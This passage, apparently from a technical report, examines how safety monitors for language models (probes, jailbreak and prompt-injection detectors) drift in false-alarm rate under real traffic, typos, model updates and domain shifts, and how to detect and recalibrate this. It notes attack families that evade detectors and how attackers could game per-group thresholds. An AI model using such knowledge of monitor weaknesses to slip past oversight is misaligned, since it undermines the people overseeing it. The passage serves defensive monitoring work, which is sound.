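On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts, the linear probe 12.4% to 19.8%, GradSafe 7.8% to 30.4%, and the perplexity detector 12.2% to 17.4%. HiddenDetect came closest to the budget, flagging 2.6% to 9.8%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts.

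Most combinations stayed above the range expected from chance with a calibration set of 200 prompts, even after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. When they set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample, MTK still flagged fewer real users' prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold.

MTK and the linear probe also had Dolly prompts in their reference data, which lowered their thresholds. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector has no reference data and still flagged more than twice its budget on every model. Real users' messages seem to differ from Dolly prompts in ways that several kinds of detector pick up.

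Some of the messages labeled benign might also have been attacks, especially in WildChat, which was labeled automatically. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of jailbreaking made little difference, although less obvious attacks could remain. Thresholds set on either collection of real messages transferred to the other better than the Dolly thresholds did, though imperfectly. An operator without its own traffic would therefore do better to calibrate on public conversations with real users than on curated instructions.

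### The price of an accurate threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought false alarms close to the budget, but the detectors missed many more attacks. The table shows the linear probe's results, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold, 5% budget | Detection, ToxicChat threshold, 1% budget |
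|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The attacks and the probe were the same under both 5% thresholds, so about 25 percentage points of the original 95.4% detection rate on Llama 2 came from flagging a fifth of real users instead of a twentieth. The relative drop in detection ranged from 22% on Llama 3 to 47% on Vicuna. GradSafe's detection rate on Mistral fell by more than half, from 75.4% to 35.0%.

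These losses may be slightly overstated. On three of the four models, the probe's new threshold flagged only 2.8% to 4.0% of the ToxicChat test prompts, so it was somewhat higher than the budget required. Resetting a threshold can also improve detection if the old one was too high. HiddenDetect's old threshold on Mistral flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts, and resetting it raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

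An operator could knowingly keep the old threshold. If an alarm only sends the conversation to a second checker, flagging 20% of benign requests to catch 95% of attacks might be acceptable. But an operator who believes only 5% of benign requests are flagged will provide a quarter of the capacity the second checker needs.

At a 1% budget, no detector that read internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but detected only 17.4% of attacks at that budget.

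Average detection rates also hide large differences between attacks. With its new 5% threshold, MTK on Llama 2 caught 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 3.4% of harmful requests translated into Zulu, although its AUROC for the Zulu requests was 0.902. The perplexity detector was weak overall, but on three of the models, with a 1% false-alarm budget, it caught every attack in a family that adds an odd string of characters to the request. The other detectors caught almost none of those attacks. Running both kinds of detector would help, but the operator would have to divide the false-alarm budget between them.

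### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Real messages show how a threshold behaves on typical traffic. The operator also needs benign prompts chosen to be difficult for the monitor, to find out which legitimate users are flagged most often. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program shares words with requests about violence.

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a probe's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on benign prompts from a different data set. The probe then flagged 27% of XSTest's safe prompts, or 31% when it was built on one model and adapted to another. When they instead set thresholds on random halves of the safe XSTest prompts, the false-alarm rate on the other halves was close to 5%, as expected when calibration and test prompts are exchangeable.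 At these thresholds, the original probe still detected 86% of the unsafe prompts, and the adapted one 81%. The score mostly separated safe from unsafe prompts, and the high false-alarm rate came from the choice of calibration data.

A model update can make false alarms on harder benign prompts much more common. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary benign prompts flagged 5.3% of the safe XSTest prompts before the update and 48% afterwards.

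OR-Bench is a larger collection of prompts that seem toxic but aren't, and researchers often use its thousand hardest. *Exstill* (2026) ran six safety classifiers that read text on these prompts, and the share flagged ranged from 7.2% to 90.5%. The classifiers differed much less in detecting harm. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, one of the developers' own classifiers flagged under half as many prompts as a public classifier, though the two scored within a point of each other at detecting harm. Users would notice this difference in false alarms, but ordinary detection tests would hardly distinguish the two classifiers.

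Attack detectors need to be tested on other examples, such as NotInject, a set of benign prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three text-based detectors flagged 13%, 19% and 46% of the NotInject prompts, with thresholds fixed beforehand to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts. Probes may do better here because they can use the model's internal representation of a sentence's meaning. On 100 harmless prompts with trigger words, Alpman and Altun's adapted probe raised no false alarms, while two text-based classifiers flagged 22% and 43%. Alpman and Altun wrote and checked these prompts themselves, so real users' messages could be harder.

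A test set should cover conversations as well as single prompts. To test their cyber misuse monitors, Kramár and colleagues included short cybersecurity requests that look like attacks, long harmless discussions of cybersecurity, and prompts unrelated to the subject.

### Domains left out of training

An operator can simulate an unfamiliar domain by fitting the score and setting the threshold on all domains but one, then counting the false alarms on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain.

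In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used this method with 18 data sets of attacks and benign prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but 0.912 when each test data set was left out of training. Many of the data sets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising which data set a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the source data set from the activations about 89% of the time.

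David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) extended the test to 29 data sets in *Latent Undertow* and reported results for each. The table gives the false-positive rates of two probes on benign data sets left out of training. One is a linear probe that reads a single token, and the other learns how much weight to give each token.

| Data set left out | Linear probe | Weighted-token probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python exercises | 0.1% | 0.0% |
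| Dolly instructions | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Customer support | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Creative writing | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Enron emails | 25.5% | 34.9% |
| OpenOrca questions | 39.1% | 3.8% |
| Single requests using software tools | 92.7% | 0.5% |
| Conversations using software tools | 99.6% | 97.2% |

The researchers flagged every prompt that scored above 0.5 instead of setting the threshold to meet a chosen budget. The rates therefore show how much domains differ, but not how far a calibrated threshold would drift. The training data included about 6,000 attacks involving tools or agents, so the probes may have learned to associate that format with attacks.

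The low rates are also less reassuring than they look, because the probe had already seen plenty of similar material. When the Python exercises were left out, two other sets of Python prompts remained in training. To test an unfamiliar domain, an operator has to remove everything that resembles it from both the training and calibration sets.

Different domains can require different thresholds even when the detector works in all of them. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that measures how often a large model accepts the words proposed by a smaller one, and treats a low rate as suspicious. It doesn't read activations. On clean inputs, the average acceptance rate was 0.83 for school mathematics and 0.68 for news summaries, because a summary can continue in more ways. A threshold just below the usual range for mathematics would flag many harmless summaries, yet the detector separated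 clean from backdoored summaries with an AUROC of 0.874.

A new domain can also lower the alarm rate. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) used a probe to look for text that a model had memorised, with a threshold that 10% of the calibration text exceeded. In other material, the share above the threshold ranged from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions. These aren't false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled which passages were memorised. A rate far below the budget is still worth investigating, because the monitor may be missing attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

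### Typing errors

David and colleagues cite earlier research that found typing or grammatical errors in more than 40% of real users' inputs. To test how such errors affect probes, they added a few to each prompt, such as a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, a stray capital or a missing full stop. They changed an average of 3.3 characters per prompt.

Their linear probe read the activations at the last token of the user's message. On the misspelled prompts, its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate and by 2.8 points at a 5% rate. The researchers had already reset the threshold on these prompts, so recalibration alone can't recover the loss.

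On a scale from 0 to 1, misspellings raised the score by more than 0.185 for 5% of benign prompts and lowered it by more than 0.49 for 5% of malicious ones. David and colleagues do not report how many misspelled benign prompts would cross the old threshold, which an operator would need to know to predict false alarms.

The model usually interpreted the misspelled prompts correctly. A language model acting as judge found the user's intent preserved in 94.6% of 594 comparisons, some of which involved much heavier errors. But one wrong letter rotated the activations at that token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, while the typical angle between two unrelated prompts, measured at the end of the message, was about 35 degrees. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is most affected by errors near the end.

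The same errors lowered detection by at most half a point for probes that used the whole message. When every second word contained an error, detection fell by about 4 points for the probes that weighted tokens or picked out the highest scores, by 7 for the linear probe, and by 17 for one that averaged over all tokens.

Training the linear probe on misspelled prompts reduced its loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed 30-token passage after the user's message, and training a probe to read the activations at the end of that passage, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The passage was discarded before the model replied. These tests used one model and one layer, and their prompts mixed errors more densely than many users would. An operator can make a more realistic test set by copying the kinds of errors found in its own traffic.

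### Length and language

To test the effect of length, an operator can place the same harmless request in documents of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. If alarms become more common as the documents get longer, either the length or the added material is responsible, and trying several kinds of document helps show which. Ordinary long documents are less useful for this test because they also differ from short ones in subject and style.

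Many published results on long inputs give only AUROC. Alpman and Altun tested 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens, some with hidden instructions. Probes trained on short prompts had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a simple method based on word frequencies. Alpman and Altun did not establish why the probes did worse. The probes ranked the documents poorly, so a new threshold alone would not have fixed the monitor.

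Language raises a similar problem. Alpman and Altun's adapted probes detected prompt injections translated into Turkish with an AUROC of 0.96, but this doesn't measure how often harmless Turkish messages would exceed a threshold set on English ones. Tests with translated attacks also need equally natural benign messages in the same language, because otherwise a monitor could score well by flagging the language.

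### Difficulty on its own

Few studies isolate the effect of difficulty on false alarms, and the easy-to-hard experiments on quirky models did not count them.

Other studies compare tasks that happen to differ in difficulty. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector that tracks how activations change from layer to layer. On Llama 8B, the detector flagged 5.3% of everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection, 0.6% of difficult reasoning problems, 0.4% of exam questions and no school mathematics problems. The harder tasks caused fewer alarms, but they also had a more regular format and covered different subjects. The average false-positive rate over seven collections was 1.2%, well below the 5.3% on the messages most like ordinary use.

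*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests a monitor on five benign collections, including school mathematics and harder competition problems. The false-positive rate on replies, averaged over the five collections, was 0.04% for one model and 0.01% for another. These results are encouraging, but the averages don't show how the rate changes with difficulty. According to the report, nobody had thoroughly checked the collections for unsafe content.

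A better test would take questions with the same subject and format and sort them into bands by difficulty, for example by how many people answer them correctly. The operator would set the threshold on the easiest band and count false alarms in each of the others. Questions in different bands should have similar lengths and, unlike those in SciQ, a similar balance of answers. Models also make more honest mistakes on hard questions, and these should count as benign examples if the monitor is meant to catch deliberate deception.

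### Sample sizes and traffic shares

Each group in the test needs enough examples to reveal a problem. With 300 independent prompts and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the operator should expect three alarms, or nine if the rate has tripled. An operator who investigates whenever a group produces at least seven alarms would notice the tripling about 80% of the time and investigate an unchanged group about 3% of the time. With ten unchanged groups, the chance of at least one unnecessary investigation is just over a quarter, so it makes sense to repeat the test on new prompts before changing anything.

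The overall false-positive rate depends on how common each kind of request is, so it can't be predicted by averaging the rates for groups chosen to be difficult. If 1% of legitimate requests resemble XSTest's safe prompts and the monitor flags 27% of them, they add about 0.27 percentage points to the overall rate. That is more than a quarter of a 1% budget. Even if the monitor stayed within that budget, people who send those requests would have more than one in four of them flagged.

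## Noticing in operation that the threshold no longer holds

Testing before deployment covers only the changes the operator thought of. Once a monitor is in use, the operator has to work out from live traffic whether the false-positive rate has changed, mostly without knowing which exchanges were harmful.

### What the operator can see

An operator with no labelled traffic can watch four signals. The alarm rate is available immediately. The distribution of scores shows scores shifting below the threshold, which can give an earlier warning. Reviewers' verdicts on alarms take longer, but they separate true alarms from false ones. The operator can also rerun a stored set of benign prompts, which will raise more alarms than before only if the model or the monitor has changed.

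The alarm rate mixes two things the operator needs to separate:

alarm rate = πd + (1 − π)f

As before, π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The example service handles a million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, with d at 80% and f at 1%. If its alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, harmless requests may have changed so that f is now 3%, or an attack may have raised π to about 2.5% while f is still 1%. Either change would produce about 30,000 alarms a day.

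Operators can tell whether harmless requests have changed or an attack is under way by reviewing a random sample of 50 alarms. If harmless requests have changed, only 8 of the 30,000 alarms are real, so the sample will almost certainly contain only false alarms. If an attack is under way, about 34 of the 50 will be real. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 exchanges from all traffic would also work, because about 25 would be harmful during an attack and almost certainly none otherwise.

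At three minutes each, reviewing 50 alarms takes two and a half hours, and reviewing 1,000 exchanges takes 50 hours. The larger sample is still worth reviewing occasionally because it includes exchanges that did not trigger an alarm. Reviewers who look only at alarms will never see a new kind of attack that scores low. But if they find nothing harmful in 1,000 exchanges, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than 0.3% of traffic is harmful, which on this service could mean 3,000 harmful exchanges a day.

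Small increases in misuse are hard to detect with any of these methods. If harmful exchanges went from 10 a day to 100, the service would get about 70 more alarms a day, but the daily total already varies by chance by about 100 in either direction.

The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than the number of attacks. Nearly all traffic is benign, so the operator can estimate the rate by multiplying the share of exchanges that raise alarms by the share of those alarms that reviewers judge false. If 3% of exchanges raise alarms and 48 of 50 reviewed alarms are false, the false-positive rate is about 2.9%.

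### Comparing two sets of scores

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of scores, such as 1,000 from the calibration set and 1,000 from this week's traffic. For every possible score s, the operator calculates the share of each set at or below s, then finds the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max |F₀(s) − F₁(s)|

F₀ and F₁ are the shares in the old and new sets. For sets of n and m scores, the test signals a change at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)). This cutoff is 0.061 for two sets of 1,000 scores and 0.019 for two sets of 10,000.

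The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss changes that matter. Suppose 4% of harmless requests now come from a new group of users whose requests always score above the threshold. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 5%, but the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is only about 0.04, so a test comparing 1,000 scores from each will usually miss this change. Counting alarms would show it, because 1,000 harmless requests would trigger about 50 alarms instead of 10.

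The test can also detect changes that hardly matter. With two sets of 10,000 scores, it will usually detect a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in every score, although such a rise increases the false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.3%. It can also detect a change confined to the lowest scores, which has no effect on alarms.

### Comparing activations

A test on scores can't detect a change in activations that leaves the scores alone. Kernel tests compare the activations directly. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs, typically close to 1 when their activations nearly match and close to 0 when they are far apart. The usual statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

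MMD² = (similarity within the old set) + (similarity within the new set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the statistic is close to zero. To set the cutoff, the operator pools the two sets, then many times over shuffles the pool, splits it into groups of the original sizes and recalculates the statistic. The test signals a change at the 5% level if the original value is among the top 5% of all the values, including itself.

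The extra sensitivity is only partly useful for checking a threshold, because it also means detecting activation changes that leave the scores, and therefore the false-positive rate, unchanged.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to activations from a late layer of image classifiers, to detect attacks that change an image's pixels slightly so that the classifier misreads it. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy caught 29% of batches of 10 attacked images and 83% of batches of 50. A test that compared how widely the activations were spread caught every batch, even those of 10. Another test adds random noise to each image and compares how much the activations vary in response.

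Batches are easier to judge than single inputs because averaging cancels much of the random variation. Suppose an attack raises every score by half a standard deviation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on single inputs catches 12.6% of the attacked inputs. A test on the average of 50 independent inputs catches 97% of attacked batches, because the average varies only about a seventh as much as a single score. However, an alarm applies to the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues show how to calculate each image's contribution to the result, which would help reviewers decide where to look first. The limit on false alarms still applies only to the batch, not to individual images.

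The same averaging makes batch tests more sensitive to small benign shifts. Zhou and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten kinds of object as the original data. The test based on noise flagged 7.77% of these harmless batches and the test based on spread flagged 9.75%, instead of the intended 5%. Both tests caught every batch of attacked images. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that only 1% of the harmless new batches exceeded them, the two tests still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked batches.

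These results are encouraging, but the benign shift was mild and the researchers used examples of it to choose the new thresholds, so an operator would need examples of the benign shifts it wants to tolerate. Attacked inputs also made up a large share of the data. In a separate experiment with batches of 1,000 images, their combined test caught 96% of batches when 10% of the images were attacked, 40% when 5% were, and 7% when 1% were. The last figure is little more than the false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that detecting attacks when the share of attacked inputs is halved takes about four times as many examples.

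Most language-model services presumably have far less than 1% harmful traffic, so a batch test on ordinary traffic would be of little use for detecting isolated attacks. If the test did detect a change, the most likely cause would be a change in legitimate use. The test is therefore better suited to warning that a threshold may be out of date than to catching misuse.

### Tests that can run continuously

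An operator who runs a 5% test every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false signal, if the tests are independent. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false signal over the whole period, however often the operator looks.

A conformal test martingale checks whether traffic has changed by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler. Each new input gets a conformal p-value, based on the rank of its score among the calibration scores and all earlier new scores. If traffic hasn't changed, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random). The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will not be evenly spread. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p each time, so a wealth of 1 becomes 1.4 after a p-value of 0.1, or 0.6 after a p-value of 0.9.

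These factors average 1 while nothing changes, so the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. An operator who waits for a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false signal. If scores rose so much that every p-value was 0.1, wealth would pass 100 after 14 inputs. Real p-values would vary, and wealth would grow more slowly.

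In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), an early application to deployed models, wealth began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the learning method whose accuracy had fallen most.

The basic version of the test detects a change more slowly after a long quiet period. While nothing changes, the factors average 1, but a gambler who always makes the bet above typically loses about 4.4% of the remaining wealth per input. After 100 quiet inputs, the wealth is about 0.01, and reaching 100 takes 28 inputs instead of 14 if each has a p-value of 0.1. After 1,000 quiet inputs, it takes about 148. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

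Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every input and combine the results, so that some gamblers always start just before the change. The detection delay then grows only logarithmically with the time before the change. In a simulation where scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted test detected the latest change they tried about 350 times faster than the test without restarts. The test has to signal early because new inputs join the set used for comparison, so the new kind of traffic comes to look normal.

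An operator who can tolerate an occasional false signal may prefer to set a minimum average run length, which is the average number of inputs before a false signal. On a service with a million exchanges a day, an average run length of 20,000 allows about 50 false signals a day. Allowing one a month would require an average run length of 30 million. With the restarted test, the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so this 1,500-fold increase would make detection about 74% slower. A false signal can still come early, but with the restarted test the chance of one within the first m inputs is at most m divided by the chosen run length.

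### WATCH

Standard martingales test whether anything about the data has changed, so they can signal a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that predicted ranges for people's medical spending. The researchers changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The standard martingale signalled a change, even though the ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended, and became more reliable.

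WATCH runs two martingales together, one of which monitors only the inputs. When that one detects a change, the main martingale starts giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current inputs, and it signals only if the results still look wrong after this adjustment. The main martingale did not signal in the medical spending test. On artificially brightened images, it signalled for a severe change but not for mild or moderate ones. If both martingales signal, the inputs have probably moved too far for the adjustment to work, but if only the main one does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

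On three data sets where that relation changed, the main martingale signaled after an average of 116 to 190 examples, while a method that tracked the model's errors directly needed 537 to 803. The martingale had at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false signal.

An activation monitor can't easily use the whole method, because the main martingale requires the correct answer for every example. For a monitor, the correct answer is a reviewer's verdict on whether the exchange was harmful. If traffic is unlabelled, the operator has only the martingale that uses just the inputs, and it reacts to benign and harmful changes alike. Prinster and colleagues also ran their tests on small prediction models, not language models.

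### Testing only for more false alarms

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed tests that ignore changes unless a model makes more errors. An operator can treat each false alarm as an error. The method calculates an upper limit on the error rate in the original data and a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. It signals when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every exchange.

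The method reacts slowly to late changes because it averages over all the time since deployment. If the false-positive rate is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 3%, the average takes another 34 days to exceed 1.5%, even if both rates are known exactly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead presents a method that looks for a point where the error rate changed and has a shorter expected delay for larger increases.

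A gambler can also bet directly on false alarms. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the false-positive rate has risen from at most 1% to 3%. The gambler's wealth triples after each false alarm and falls by about 2% after every other exchange. If the rate really is 3%, wealth reaches 100 after roughly 350 exchanges. About 10 of these raise alarms, which reviewers can check in about half an hour. Detecting a rise to 1.5%, with the bets adjusted to match, takes about 4,200 exchanges and 63 reviewed alarms. Reviewing the alarms takes longer than collecting the exchanges, since a service with a million exchanges a day handles 4,200 in about six minutes.

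A language model can do some of the reviewing if people check a sample of its verdicts. Suppose it labels 90% of 10,000 alarms false. People also review a random 200 of those alarms and label 94% false, compared with the model's 88% on the same 200. The corrected estimate is 90% + (94% − 88%) = 96%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds a sequential test on such estimates. The test's limit on false signals holds however bad the model's verdicts are, although bad verdicts make the test slower to signal.

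Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, avoid the need for human verdicts by training a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then tracking how many inputs it marks. The method can work even if the second model is fairly inaccurate. In their tests, usually no more than a quarter of the marks were wrong, even after the data changed. But doing without human verdicts requires an assumption, in this case that wrong marks do not become more common in use. If they do, the limit on false signals no longer holds. A benign shift that makes an activation monitor less accurate could easily do the same to the second model.

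### Eighteen model updates

Shire and Kim provide the best measurements so far of how well different checks detect a threshold that no longer works. Their monitors were linear probes with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts, and only the language model changed. The 18 comparisons mentioned earlier cover 16 public updates, two of which were each tested on two data sets.

Most of the first nine cases involved turning a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine cases were mainly later training steps and new releases of models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.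 The table shows five of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2, a later training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
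| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is the worst case mentioned earlier, in which the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change of the 18. The multiplier is slightly higher than the two rates imply because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. The last row may be more dangerous, because the monitor lost half its detections and users would have had fewer false alarms to complain about.

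With thresholds set for a looser 5% target, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in five cases and fell by more than half in one.

### Which checks caught the damage

The researchers compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and model layer from the first group. They counted a change as damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The first check in the table flags a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 or a value below 0.70. The second applies the normal-curve formula from the previous section to the stored benign prompts' scores before and after the update. The third counts how many stored prompts exceed the threshold, and the fourth applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to their scores.

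| Check | Damaging changes caught | Other changes cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drop in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| New count of alarms on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught slightly more damage than the others, but it also flagged nearly half of the changes that did not seriously harm the threshold. Counting alarms also gave some wrong results, probably in part because 1% of 1,000 stored prompts is only ten, and a count that small varies a lot by chance.

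About two thirds of the 156 changes were damaging, far more than an operator should expect if most updates are minor. If only 5% were damaging and the estimated-rate check performed equally well, about a third of its warnings would be correct. Because the check needs only one pass of the stored prompts through the new model, an operator could easily follow up a false warning with a larger set of benign prompts.

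The averages also hide some failures. For the Qwen update, the estimated-rate check missed most of the few damaged layers.

### Resetting the threshold after an update

Shire and Kim then ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set new thresholds from the scores. In all nine cases in the first group, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator has to keep the prompts, not just their scores, because scores from the old model are not valid for the new one.

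Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, detection doubled from 39.6% to 79.1% after the update, along with the false alarms, then fell to 35.1% after the reset. In most other cases, detection after the reset was close to the old rate or above it.

Resetting the threshold using live traffic was riskier than using stored prompts. One method chose the new threshold so that the same share of unlabelled traffic exceeded it as before the update. This worked well when 1% of traffic was harmful before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold to keep the alarm rate constant, and the monitor detected only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

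### When the inputs change instead

Shire and Kim changed the model and kept the prompts, so their results apply only partly to a benign shift. If only the users change, the stored prompts get the same scores as before. Rerunning them can't detect the change, and the two most useful checks in the study would both miss it. The operator needs new prompts that somebody has established are benign.

AUROC's weakness carries over, as does the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's tendency to flag harmless changes. The estimate based on mean and spread is less certain to work because it can be too low when only some of the traffic changes.

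The stored prompts can still help the operator find out why the alarm rate changed. If they raise more alarms than before, the operator can use them to reset the threshold. If their scores are unchanged, the inputs must have changed, and reviewers can check a random sample of recent alarms. If nearly all of those alarms are false, the operator can start collecting benign examples of the new traffic. If many are real, the threshold should stay where it is while the operator deals with the attack.

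## Correcting the threshold for changed traffic

When harmless requests have changed, the most direct repair is to collect new benign examples and reset the threshold. The usual calibration guarantees apply if the examples represent current traffic and reviewers label them correctly. The obstacle is review time. Certifying a threshold for a 1% budget requires at least 299 benign examples, which take about 15 hours to review at three minutes each. Reducing the standard deviation of the realised rate to a tenth of the budget requires 10,000 examples, or 500 hours of review.

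Reviewers can skip most of this work because the threshold depends only on the highest benign scores. Suppose the operator draws 10,000 recent exchanges at random, including any that raised alarms, and sorts them by score. Reviewers start at the top, discard the harmful exchanges and stop at the hundredth benign one, whose score becomes the new 1% threshold. The review takes a little over five hours if few of the top exchanges are harmful. Harmful exchanges may remain unread further down the list, but 50 of them would move the correct rank by only half a place.

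### Separate thresholds for each group

A new threshold for all traffic works only while the mix of requests stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of easy benign requests and 5.5% of hard ones. If 10% of requests are hard, the overall false-positive rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

If half of them become hard, the rate is

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%

The proportions of easy and hard requests have changed, but the requests within each group have not. An operator can therefore keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, whatever the mix, by setting a separate threshold for each group that gives it a 1% rate. This also stops users with hard questions from getting eleven times as many false alarms as everyone else.

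Each group needs its own calibration set, so certifying ten groups at 1% takes 2,990 benign examples. The operator also needs a way to assign every new request to a group. Subject and language are fairly easy to detect, but nobody has measured the difficulty of a new question. A classifier can estimate it, and its mistakes do not invalidate the thresholds as long as the operator uses the same classifier to sort the calibration examples. The limit then applies to requests that the classifier labels hard, whether or not people would agree.

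Separate thresholds give attackers a reason to make harmful requests look difficult, for example by wrapping them in graduate-level chemistry. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the threshold for hard requests is about one standard deviation higher than the one for easy requests. Suppose harmful requests average three standard deviations above easy benign ones, regardless of how difficult they look. The monitor then detects 75% of the harmful requests that it treats as easy and 38% of those that it treats as hard. This gap in detection disappears if difficulty raises harmful scores as much as benign ones, which the operator can check by planting harmful examples in each group.

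If the operator can't tell which group a request belongs to, it can use the highest of the group thresholds for everyone. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proves that this rule keeps errors within the limit in every group, provided each group's own threshold does. The paper applies it to models that run under several settings, but the same argument holds for subjects or difficulty bands. In the example, the monitor would flag 1% of hard benign requests and only about 0.05% of easy ones, so it would miss more easy harmful requests than it has to under the budget.

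### Giving old examples new weights

An operator with too few examples for separate thresholds can keep the old calibration set and count some examples more heavily. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this without losing the conformal guarantee. The weight of each example is its density ratio, which measures how much more common that kind of input is in current traffic than in the calibration set:

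w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

P is the distribution of the calibration inputs and Q the distribution of current benign inputs.

We can justify these weights by pooling the m calibration inputs with one new benign input and working out how likely each is to be the new one, given only the pooled values. Without a shift, all m + 1 inputs are equally likely. With a shift, the probability that input i is the new one is proportional to Q(xᵢ) times the product of P over all the other inputs. That expression equals w(xᵢ) times the product of P over all m + 1 inputs. The latter product is the same for every i, so this probability is w(xᵢ) divided by the total weight of all m + 1 inputs.

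The conformal p-value therefore replaces counts with weights:

p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples]

The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. If every weight is 1, p is the ordinary conformal p-value. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) uses a version with random tie-breaking to select promising candidates, such as drug molecules, and extends it to detecting outliers when normal cases have changed. For a single test, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

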